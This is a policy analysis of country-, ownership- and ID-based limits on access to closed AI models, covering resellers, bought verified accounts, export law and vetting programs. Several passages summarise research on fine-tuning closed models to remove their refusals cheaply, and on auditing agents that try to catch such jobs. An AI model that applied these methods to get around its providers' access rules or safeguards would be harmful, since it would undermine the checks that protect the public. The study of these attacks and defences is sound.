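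Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more because many of them have to publish in a foreign language. The Asian comparison addresses this by comparing China with countries like South Korea, and it still shows no sign that the restriction reduced use, though it can't rule out other differences in demand. The classifier also detects only help with abstracts, so the study underestimates use in supported countries if scientists there used ChatGPT mainly for other tasks.

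Bao and colleagues tested a weak restriction. To open an account, a user needed an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country. Polishing an abstract also takes only one short request, which a friend abroad could make. The study is good evidence that a location filter doesn't stop light use by motivated people, but it provides little evidence about heavy use or ID checks.

### Overseas affiliates and cloud accounts

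Large companies often already have subsidiaries in supported countries. Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly reached Claude through overseas entities, cloud services and virtual private networks, according to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026). It is unclear how much either company used Claude.

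A virtual private network is the only one of these routes that disguises the user's location. An overseas subsidiary is actually in a supported country, so it could buy from OpenAI openly, as the Chinese-owned units in Singapore do, but it breaks Anthropic's ownership rule. A cloud account makes the user harder for Anthropic to identify, because Anthropic may not see the provider's customer records.

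NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies use these routes as well as aggregators that hide details about the user, premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers, and a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations". The companies spread their requests over several routes, so blocking one doesn't necessarily stop them.

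Three Chinese AI labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so the volume on a typical account would not have looked odd.

### Unauthorized resellers

People without a foreign subsidiary can buy from a reseller, which forwards their requests through accounts it controls. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", which it defines as services that sell access in restricted regions using their own credentials and don't document where the access comes from. The definition excludes Microsoft's cloud and openly documented routers such as OpenRouter.

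The researchers began with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects whose public code used a language model's API, and 21 of those (23%) used at least one shadow API. They then searched other code for the same addresses and identified 17 services used in 187 papers. Most of those papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

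Low prices attract customers too, including some who could buy directly. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts the price of credit from "account pools" at 5% to 30% of the official price. Many accounts in these pools are stolen or leaked, or come from subscriptions bought at a discount. One seller on a Chinese second-hand marketplace advertised unlimited use for 44.9 yuan a month, roughly $6.

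The same commentary describes b.ai, a platform that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun opened in May 2026. It sells access to GPT, Claude, Gemini and Chinese models, and users can pay anonymously. By early July it had more than 2 million users and had handled up to 18.69 billion tokens (word fragments) in a day. That peak averages only about 9,000 tokens per user, or a few long exchanges, so many users probably collected the free sign-up credit and did little else. Some of the traffic went to Chinese models, which users in China can get without a reseller.

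### What the buyer gets

A customer who pays a reseller for GPT-5 can't see which model answers. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular services. They used fingerprinting, which means sending a model specially chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of known models.

Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the test, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API but only about 37% through the resellers. In safety tests, some of the resellers' versions gave less harmful answers than the official model, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness.

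Fingerprinting gives probabilities, so a failed test does not prove that the seller swapped the model. Worse answers can also come from an overloaded service. The results cover three of the 17 services and a limited period, and two of the eight models came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Still, the results suggest that counts of resold access overstate how many excluded users have the model they paid for. Some have probably been using a cheaper substitute without knowing it.

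Other resellers attack their customers. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study summarized by 虎嗅网, tested 28 paid resellers and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into the answers, 17 tried to use Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. The researchers caught only a small share of the resellers misbehaving, but a reseller sees everything its customers send, and it is hard to tell which ones are honest.

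### Accounts verified by someone else

ID checks have created a market for accounts that have already passed them. In November 2026, the Hong Kong news site HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts registered to people in Indonesia, according to SecurityLab. The accounts cost 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $350), depending on the subscription plan, and the sellers did not guarantee that Anthropic would not close them.

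In a viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote, a user said he had ridden 1,500 kilometers by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to pass identity checks in person so that he could resell the accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that he completed any such deal.

A real person with a genuine ID passes all three of NIST's steps, because the check correctly establishes who the applicant is. That person can then transfer the account to someone else, and better document checks won't prevent this. To catch it, a developer has to detect later that someone else is using the account, or require the original applicant to repeat a face check.

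ID checks are designed to catch forged documents. Members of Chinese-language forums discuss services that generate fake IDs with AI, but complain about the quality and warn that the operators may be collecting users' photos. Persona analyzed more than 27 million selfies that its clients in various industries had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, and found that 76.5% of these attempts did not involve AI-generated images. The figures cover only attempts that were caught, so they don't show how many forgeries got through.

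For a single user, the reported prices are more a nuisance than a barrier, and a large operation could afford them too. If the labs in Anthropic's case had needed verified accounts, 24,000 of them at the lowest advertised price of 350 yuan each would have cost 8.4 million yuan, or about $1.2 million. Finding 24,000 willing people, and replacing them whenever Anthropic closed their accounts, would probably have been harder than paying.

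OpenAI's limit on reusing an ID also hinders bulk purchases. *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), a June commentary from 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), overstates this effect when it argues that the limit completely blocks the hoarding and resale of accounts. Huxiu's October commentary still describes a busy trade in pooled accounts, most likely because ordinary subscriptions and API accounts don't need organization verification. The limit should matter more for models and features that only verified organizations can use.

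### Detection and OpenAI's approval rule

Anthropic stepped up its efforts to detect indirect access from China after the July reports. On July 8, a new privacy policy took effect that, according to Huxiu's June commentary, lets Anthropic ask users to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances". The account closures of October and November followed. In September, Persona introduced a tool that re-examines suspicious checks after a user has passed, but it is not known whether Anthropic uses it.

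OpenAI has focused on networks of linked accounts. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) that draws on OpenAI's November 20 report *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the company closes thousands of these accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, and the rate rose sharply in the summer. OpenAI targets people it suspects of copying its models, wherever they live, so the figures don't measure use from unsupported countries. The rise could also reflect either more evasion or better detection.

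OpenAI's rule for intermediaries, announced on October 21 and in force since November 20, 2026, targets the resale of model access. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, must first get OpenAI's review and approval. An app that only uses a model for its own features, such as a travel website with a GPT-based trip planner, needs no approval.

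Approved platforms must apply safeguards, investigate misuse and coordinate enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). For example, 虎嗅网 explains that a user banned on one platform should not be able to continue on another. Customers can also send OpenAI a "SafetyID", a code that distinguishes end users without revealing who they are. Without this code, OpenAI sees all of a reseller's customers as a single caller and may have to cut them all off to stop one.

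OpenAI's supported-country list still applies to a platform's users, but a SafetyID doesn't show where a user is, what passport they hold or who owns their employer. A platform that accepts anonymous customers, as b.ai does, would have trouble investigating misuse. Huxiu's commentator expects it to either change its business model or drop GPT.

The approval rule will probably most affect companies that want to operate legally. OpenRouter, which publishes where its access comes from, can apply. A seller who depends on stolen accounts was already breaking OpenAI's rules and has no reason to apply, so OpenAI still has to find and close those accounts. The rule has been in force for only two weeks, which is too short to judge its effect on prices or supply.

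### Fine-tuning through someone else's account

There seems to be no published evidence on fine-tuning through resold or borrowed accounts. Zhang and colleagues tested only prompting. The way fine-tuning works suggests that fewer excluded users get access to it than to prompting, at least through resellers.

Losing an account disrupts fine-tuning more than prompting. A prompt takes seconds, and if a developer closes the account, the reseller can send the next prompt through another account and the customer may never notice. A fine-tuning customer has to upload a dataset, wait for training to finish, and then keep using the same account, because the tuned model is available only there. If the developer closes that account, the customer loses the model and has to pay for training again. The 350-yuan account with no guarantee is therefore a poor choice for a fine-tuning project that took weeks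 to prepare.

The customer also has to trust the reseller with the training data and the finished model. The data may include a company's records or its experts' corrections, and whoever controls the account can read the data, copy it or sell access to the model. A dishonest reseller could train a cheap open-weight model and present it as GPT-4.1. The customer could test whether the result was good enough for the task, but would find it hard to tell which model it was.

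Fine-tuning gives the developer more to inspect. OpenAI and Microsoft screen training files, and a dataset can reveal the customer's language, industry or even name. OpenAI also required a verified organization for reinforcement fine-tuning, so the limit on reusing IDs became a direct obstacle for resellers.

None of this hinders an overseas affiliate much. It has its own long-term account, pays its own bills and can keep a tuned model for as long as the provider supports it. If a developer checks only location, the affiliate can fine-tune openly. If the developer also has an ownership rule, the affiliate can keep its access until someone looks up its shareholders. Restrictions on fine-tuning are therefore likely to stop a student in Minsk or a small firm in Chengdu more reliably than a large company with an office in Singapore.

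OpenAI has since withdrawn from fine-tuning, so new accounts no longer provide access to it, whoever verified them. Excluded users can still buy a closed model's answers and use them to train an open-weight model on their own hardware. This breaks the closed model developer's terms and gives the open-weight model only some of the closed model's abilities, but the developer can't switch off the newly trained model.

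## Does exclusion by country make fine-tuning safer?

Country rules probably do little to stop customers from training away a model's refusals. Researchers in supported countries have done this to OpenAI's models for less than two dollars, using data that passed OpenAI's screening. The rules make more sense as a defense against hostile governments, because a training file for intelligence work can look ordinary and a Chinese company may be unable to refuse an order from Beijing. But the state-backed groups that developers have caught came mostly from countries that were already excluded.

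### Lost refusals and state use

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a network. A customer with fine-tuning access may be able to undo that training and then repeat the requests.

A government might instead use fine-tuning to make a model better at work that a commercial model would usually accept anyway, such as sorting intercepted messages or summarizing reports on foreign shipyards. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool of this sort, ChatBIT, by fine-tuning a version of Meta's Llama. Llama's weights were available for download, so no supported-country list could have stopped them. There appears to be no public case of a military fine-tuning a closed model through a commercial API.

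### Experiments on closed models

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the most capable models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers train, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They gave each tuned model 60 harmful requests, and another model scored the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible to the person asking). Their most effective method reached scores of 0.8 or more. A training job cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models they tested for general knowledge did about as well as before fine-tuning.

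The scoring measured whether an answer was direct, specific and convincing, but not whether it was correct. So the experiment shows that the tuned models complied with requests for help with serious crimes, but it doesn't show that their help would have worked.

A newer experiment was cheaper and harder to detect. In April 2026, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train models on ten examples, the minimum OpenAI accepts, none of which was harmful or looked suspicious (*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, 2026). They then gave each tuned model 300 harmful instructions, five times each, and had another model judge the answers. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 70.2% of the time, about 10.6 times as often as before tuning, and the training cost about $1.70. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, reached 81.7% for about ten cents.

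Customers can also cause this damage without meaning to. Yoon and colleagues tuned an open-weight model for a realistic, legitimate purpose, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 11.3% to 87.3%. Checking a customer's passport would not reveal this danger, and neither would an honest statement of purpose, because the customer does not know about it.

Yoon and colleagues work in Seoul, and Murphy and colleagues in Berkeley and Montreal. All three cities are in countries OpenAI supports, so a location rule would have admitted both teams. OpenAI's ID requirement for fine-tuning probably wouldn't have affected the experiments either, because it applied only to reinforcement fine-tuning, which neither team used.

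People whom a developer excludes can turn to open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that further training of OpenAI's gpt-oss cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without much loss of ability. Excluding someone from a closed model therefore prevents harm only to the extent that the model is more capable than those they can download. GPT-4.1, the best model OpenAI still lets customers tune, dates from April 2025, and several Chinese open-weight models are more than a year newer. Excluding a country from GPT-4.1 therefore probably denies a skilled misuser very little. Excluding a country from a service that tunes current closed models, such as Microsoft's, could matter more.

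### Checks on the data and the tuned model

Developers can look for harmful fine-tuning directly, whoever the customer is. OpenAI screens the training file and then tests the finished model. Its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning lists 13 categories for these tests, including violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If a tuned model gives too many bad answers in any category, OpenAI blocks its release and tells the customer which categories the model failed. Microsoft stops a job if the training data contains content above a set severity level, and evaluates the tuned model before the customer can use it.

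These checks catch some attacks. OpenAI consistently blocked an older method when Yoon and colleagues tried it on the GPT-4.1 models, but their own method got through. Providers can't find every attack by inspecting training examples individually. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks in which every example is harmless by itself.

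Screening also stops legitimate work. A customer in the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* ran every line of a training file through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service still rejected the file as unsafe. The customer could change the data and try again, which someone in an unsupported country can't do.

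A more thorough approach is to have an AI agent audit each job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and give the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful jobs, all of which had passed existing defenses, and five legitimate ones, auditing each 20 times. With the threshold set so that the agent wrongly flagged legitimate jobs in 1% of audits, it flagged harmful jobs in 56.2% of audits.

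The 1% false alarm rate is fragile because it represents one false alarm in 100 audits, 20 for each of five legitimate fine-tunes. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the same agent caught only 6.2%, although a version with fewer tools still caught 45.3%. A provider with thousands of customers would need a much larger test before it could trust either figure.

None of these checks is designed to detect use by states. A file of translated naval reports contains no harmful requests, and a model tuned on it may refuse to help with bombs just as it did before. For this harm, the customer's identity matters more than the file's contents, which is the best argument for checking identity.

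### Traceability and exclusion

Developers often combine an identity check with a country rule by requiring an ID from a supported country. The identity check lets a developer connect an account to a person, investigate what that person did, and keep them out if they are banned. The country rule excludes people before they have done anything.

Bans depend on identification. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that OpenAI may block an individual end user of a customer's app for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It warns that the block works only if the customer keeps that user from opening a new account, and that the whole organization can lose access after repeated violations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling the most capable systems, applies the same idea more broadly. It would grant access according to legitimate need, with identification,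 logs and the ability to revoke access, so that someone is accountable for every use.

A foreign passport can identify a user as well as a local driver's license. If the Russian citizen in Auckland misused a model after showing her Russian passport, the developer would know whom to ban. A developer that refuses the passport loses that information, and some of the people it turns away will come back through resellers, where it knows less about them. A country rule can therefore make ordinary misusers harder to trace.

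One good reply is that identification deters people partly through the threat of prosecution. That threat is mostly ineffective in Moscow, where the police are unlikely to act on a complaint from San Francisco about an attack on an American hospital, though a ban still works there.

The other reply is that a government can give an intelligence officer several genuine passports under different names, which gets around OpenAI's limit of one account per person. Refusing IDs from a hostile state prevents this. Its intelligence service could still use foreign recruits or front companies, methods such services know well, but that would take more effort. This argument supports refusing IDs from a few states that run such operations, but not from the Central African Republic, which Anthropic leaves off its list of supported countries.

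### Can a Chinese company refuse its government?

Anthropic justifies its ownership rule by arguing that an authoritarian government can give a company orders it can't realistically refuse, and that the company controls its foreign subsidiaries. On this view, the only safe course is to deny those subsidiaries the model.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep what they know of it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help. Article 28 allows warnings and up to 15 days' detention for people who obstruct intelligence work, separate from any criminal charges. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organizations, but the law does not set up an independent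 court where a company could object.

Article 35 of China's 2021 Data Security Law requires organizations and individuals to cooperate when the police or state security agencies lawfully collect data for national security or criminal investigations. The law mainly covers data processing inside China.

Neither law has a provision on foreign subsidiaries. The National Intelligence Law allows the agencies to operate abroad, and its "all organizations" could include a Singapore company with a Chinese parent or only organizations under Chinese jurisdiction. Lawyers argued about this during the dispute over Huawei, the telecommunications company:

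- Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun stated in a 2018 declaration, which Huawei submitted to US regulators, that Chinese law did not authorize the government to make Huawei plant back doors in its equipment, and that the intelligence law did not extend to its subsidiaries abroad.
- The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law could apply to all subsidiaries of a Chinese group, wherever they were.
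- Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, criticized the declaration in a 2019 paper. In his view, the wording of statutes reveals little about what the Chinese state can demand, because the law doesn't effectively constrain it.
- Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center argued in 2024 that commentators read too much into Article 7, which states a general duty more than it creates a sweeping power. He also thought the law mattered less than the pressure that officials can apply without it.

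Clarke and Daum dispute much of the commentary from opposite sides, but both of their arguments make the statute less important. If officials can pressure a company informally, a narrow reading of Article 7 doesn't protect it. Whether the law reaches abroad also matters less, because Beijing can give its order to the parent company in Hangzhou, which appoints the subsidiary's directors and can replace them if they refuse.

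It is less clear what an agency would gain from such an order. A subsidiary that fine-tunes a closed model never has the weights to hand over, but it could hand over its training data and the model's answers, or run jobs for the agency. Those jobs would all run on the developer's servers, and the developer could cut off the account at any time. A hostile agency would be in a weaker position than if it had an open-weight model, and it might hesitate to send secrets to servers in the United States. But the developer would still have to recognize the jobs as intelligence work, which is hard when the files look like ordinary translation.

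Other governments can compel companies too. The US can order American technology companies to turn over foreigners' communications for intelligence purposes and to keep the orders secret. A defender of Anthropic's rule would answer that American companies can challenge such orders before independent judges, and sometimes do. If judicial independence is the test, the rule should exclude every country whose judges defer to the government, including several where Anthropic offers its services. The argument also doesn't justify excluding a student in Caracas who has no parent company and no access to state secrets.

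There seems to be no public case of a Chinese agency forcing a foreign subsidiary to use a closed AI model on the agency's behalf. Because of the secrecy duty, outsiders would probably not hear of one, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence either way. Anthropic's rule is a precaution against a plausible risk that nobody has shown to be common.

### Where detected misuse came from

OpenAI's June 2025 report on misuse it had detected described ten cases. Eight had apparent links to countries that OpenAI does not support. OpenAI thought four of these probably originated in China, and the other four appeared to be linked to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The remaining two cases came from Cambodia and the Philippines, which OpenAI supports.

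Anthropic's August 2025 report was more mixed. It included North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies and a Chinese group that attacked Vietnamese infrastructure, but also a UK-based ransomware seller. Later that year, Anthropic disclosed the most serious case so far, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about 30 targets. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that the group used a commercially available model with its own software built around it. The group didn't need to fine-tune anything, and judging by the two companies' descriptions, neither did the users in the other cases.

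Anthropic's case against three Chinese labs, described earlier, was about copying its models, not about attacks or weapons.

These reports suggest that misuse is more common among users from unsupported countries, but they can't show by how much. Developers choose which cases to publish, and a Chinese espionage group makes a more interesting report than an American fraudster caught by a filter. Their investigators also look harder where they expect to find state-backed groups, and governments and security companies give them leads on the same few countries. Exclusion itself makes misuse look more common among the remaining users, because most harmless users in China respect the block or choose a domestic model, while those who remain have a reason to get around it. No developer reports how many users it has from each country, so outsiders can't calculate rates of misuse.

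The cases are also some evidence against the rules, because groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea got in even though all four countries were unsupported at the time. The number of other groups the rules kept out is unknown.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example can show how much the effect of excluding countries depends on the rate of misuse. Suppose 100,000 people apply for fine-tuning access and 100 of them intend misuse. Suppose also that 10,000 of the applicants come from unsupported countries, and that they are five times as likely as the rest to intend misuse.

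If *r* is the rate of misuse among the 90,000 applicants from supported countries, the rate is 5*r* among the 10,000 from unsupported countries, and there are 100 misusers in total, then 90,000*r* + 10,000 × 5*r* = 100, so *r* is 1 in 1,400. About 36 of the misusers (10,000 × 5 / 1,400) are therefore from unsupported countries. Excluding those countries stops these 36 but not the other 64, and it turns away 9,964 people who meant no harm, about 280 for each misuser stopped.

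If a fraction *f* of applicants come from unsupported countries and misuse is *k* times as common among them as among other applicants, exclusion stops *fk* / (*fk* + 1 − *f*) of all misusers. In the table, *f* stays at one tenth while the other assumptions vary, on the assumption that harmless applicants accept the refusal.

| Assumption | Misusers stopped | Others turned away | Misusers inside | Share of harm prevented |
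|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse five times as common | 36 | 9,964 | 64 | 36% |
| Misuse equally common everywhere | 10 | 9,990 | 90 | 10% |
| Misuse 36 times as common | 80 | 9,920 | 20 | 80% |
| Five times as common; half of the excluded misusers get in anyway | 18 | 9,964 | 82 | 18% |
| Five times as common and ten times as harmful | 36 | 9,964 | 64 | 85% |
| Five times as common and ten times as harmful; four in five get in anyway | 7 | 9,964 | 93 | 17% |

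The ratio of 36 comes from treating OpenAI's June 2025 cases as a fair sample and assuming that a tenth of its users came from unsupported countries. The cases are not a fair sample, so 36 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

The strongest argument for exclusion is that misuse from excluded countries may be more severe. A state-backed group can do far more damage than someone who wants to annoy a former employer. If misuse from excluded countries is ten times as harmful on average, the rule prevents 85% of the harm while stopping the same 36 people. But the most dangerous applicants are also the most able to evade the rule, because they have money, foreign offices and false papers. If four in five of them get in anyway, the rule prevents only 17% of the harm. The two sides of this debate disagree mainly about which of these rows is closest to reality, and neither has the data to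 settle it.

At the rates Egler and colleagues measured, the audit agent would catch about 56 of the 100 misusers and wrongly flag about 999 of the 99,900 others. It would catch more misusers than exclusion does in the first row, with a tenth as many mistakes, and a person could review the flagged jobs before anyone lost access.

A developer can use both the agent and the country rule, but the rule then adds less. The agent would have caught 20 of the 36 excluded misusers anyway, so the rule stops only 16 more. It also turns away nearly 9,900 additional harmless applicants, more than 600 for each extra misuser stopped. But if the misuse is intelligence work that the agent can't recognize, the country rule may be the only check that would stop it.

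### Vetting by purpose

OpenAI has tried another approach in cybersecurity, where it judges what applicants do as well as who they are. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the same request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code could come from its owner or from an attacker. OpenAI therefore lets vetted users make requests that its models would normally refuse.

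Under the program, OpenAI does the fine-tuning itself and gives approved customers the resulting model, rather than letting them fine-tune. GPT-5.4-Cyber, for example, was a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer security requests. Malicious fine-tuning customers also want fewer refusals, so the program shows how a developer might decide who gets a model that refuses less.

In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would extend the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic had given its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that a developer shouldn't decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and it promised clear, objective criteria.

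The program, now called Daybreak, has two levels. OpenAI opens Daybreak Blue to individuals and organizations for work such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red covers authorized attacks on a customer's own systems and similar work, and is generally limited to organizations. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval, and approved customers may not resell access or build it into products for others.

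Individuals must also register a physical security key, a small device for signing in, and can lose their approval if their account no longer has a key. Even after approving someone for one purpose, OpenAI still blocks requests that look like an attack.

Country still matters because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and says it can't approve accounts where the program is unavailable. OpenAI applies this rule in addition to vetting applicants by purpose, so a Belarusian hospital's security team can't get access by proving that it protects a hospital.

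Critics object more to how developers run such programs than to the idea. RUSI sees reasonable arguments for vetting experts and giving them different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, whether the criteria are public, and what a rejected applicant can do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which favors giving defenders better access than attackers, acknowledged that someone still had to work out specific know-your-customer criteria for each group of users. OpenAI's four factors are a start, but an applicant can't tell from them what would be enough to qualify.

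Others think the programs reach too few people. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) complains that they exclude everyone except a few governments, institutions and vetted defenders. That is truer of Anthropic's short list than of OpenAI's program, which individuals can apply to join. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the American think tank IAPS, finds that even US federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seem less involved than the big technology companies. It grants that those companies' products are so widely used that securing them better helps nearly everyone.

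OpenAI's handling of mistakes fits poorly with its promise of objective criteria. In August 2026 it removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process, apologized, and invited them to reapply. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that he had been approved for more than a month, but the new check found him ineligible. Support staff told him they could not restore the earlier result. According to its help page, OpenAI will not override a decision or give details of the checks behind it, so he couldn't find out which decision was wrong.

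Vetting by purpose can also admit the wrong people. A criminal may have a real job in security, and an intelligence service can set up a consulting firm with a website and a few honest clients. But vetting doesn't have to be very accurate to do better than exclusion by country, which in the first row of the table catches 36% of misusers and rejects 10% of harmless applicants. OpenAI hasn't published either rate for Daybreak.

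## What does US export policy require, and do company gates carry it out?

US export law has generally not treated a foreign customer's use of a closed model as an export, so most of the developers' country and ownership rules go further than the law. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone.

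### What the law controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to "items", which can be goods, software or technology. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it:

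- An advanced AI chip needs a license for Beijing because of its performance and its destination, while an ordinary office laptop usually doesn't.
- The laptop does need a license if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy.
- It also needs one if the buyer is unlisted but the exporter knows that a Chinese military intelligence agency will use it.

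The regulations also cover services in a few cases. American companies may not knowingly support military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and some other countries without a license, even if they transfer no item, and deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge. A developer that discovered such an agency among its customers would therefore have to stop serving it, whether or not a prompt counts as an export.

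The Treasury's sanctions are a separate body of law and apply more widely to services. They forbid most dealings with people in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupied first, with exceptions for some communications services. Its sanctions on Russia cover certain "cloud-based services", according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June order. The Treasury has no comparable ban on China or Ethiopia as a whole.

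### Why using a closed model usually isn't an export

BIS has long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American company's server does not receive an export. This applies only if the user cannot download the software and does not receive code, a license key or controlled technology in some other way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took this position in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in mid-2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

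Closed models fit this description well because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning probably fits too, since the customer never receives the altered weights, although the opinions predate fine-tuning. Most of what crosses the border is the customer's own data entering the United States.

This is the main reason OpenAI and Google could lawfully sell to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon's 1260H list names the three parent companies, but it mainly restricts what the Defense Department itself may buy and doesn't forbid private companies from selling to the firms on it. Constantin calls the arrangement a gap in US controls, and it is one if the aim is to keep American AI from those firms, but Congress never passed a law with that aim.

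### Deemed exports

An export can also happen inside the United States. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A chip designer may therefore need a license before showing certain blueprints to a foreign colleague.

The rule defines who is a foreign person, and which country they count under, differently from a passport check. US citizens, lawful permanent residents, and people with refugee status or asylum are not foreign persons. A Russian citizen with a green card is therefore not a foreign person, even if her only passport is Russian. Everyone else counts under the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, even if he keeps his Iranian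 passport.

The deemed export rule applies only to a "release", which means the person gets to see or learn the technology itself. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. The definition of a deemed export also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people can't readily read. Letting an Anthropic engineer work with Claude's weights may well count as a release, but answering a subscriber who asks Claude for a recipe almost certainly doesn't.

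### Attempts to extend control

Officials and legislators have tried several times to extend export controls to weights, cloud services or subsidiaries. The table shows the status of each attempt in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it covers or would cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Advanced chips worldwide; weights of the most advanced closed models | Never enforced; formally rescinded on November 19, 2026 |
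| Customer identification for cloud providers | Identity and owners of foreign cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024; apparently no final rule |
| Affiliates rule | Companies at least half owned by listed firms | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled items | Passed by the House in January 2026; apparently not by the Senate |
| Remote-access rule for chips | Data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned and similar firms | In force since November 19, 2026 |

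The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last week in office. The rule created a classification for model weights, 4E091, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required a license to send such weights to most countries, but it did not cover prompting a model that stays on the developer's servers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although some commentators date the rescission to that announcement. In November 2026 BIS removed most of the text, including the classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control list now has no entry written for AI models.

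The Commerce Department's proposal for cloud providers resembled a bank's know-your-customer check more than any of the developers' rules do. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or substantially controlled it. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposal concerned rented computing power on which customers run software of their choice, so it would probably not have covered ordinary API access to a finished model.

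The affiliates rule of September 2025 would extend the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, much as the Treasury does for sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule that November for one year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) added two more months. Until January 10, 2027, the restrictions do not cover a listed company's Singapore subsidiary merely because of its parent. Even if the rule were in force, it would apply to exports of items, so it would not by itself stop the subsidiary from using a closed model.

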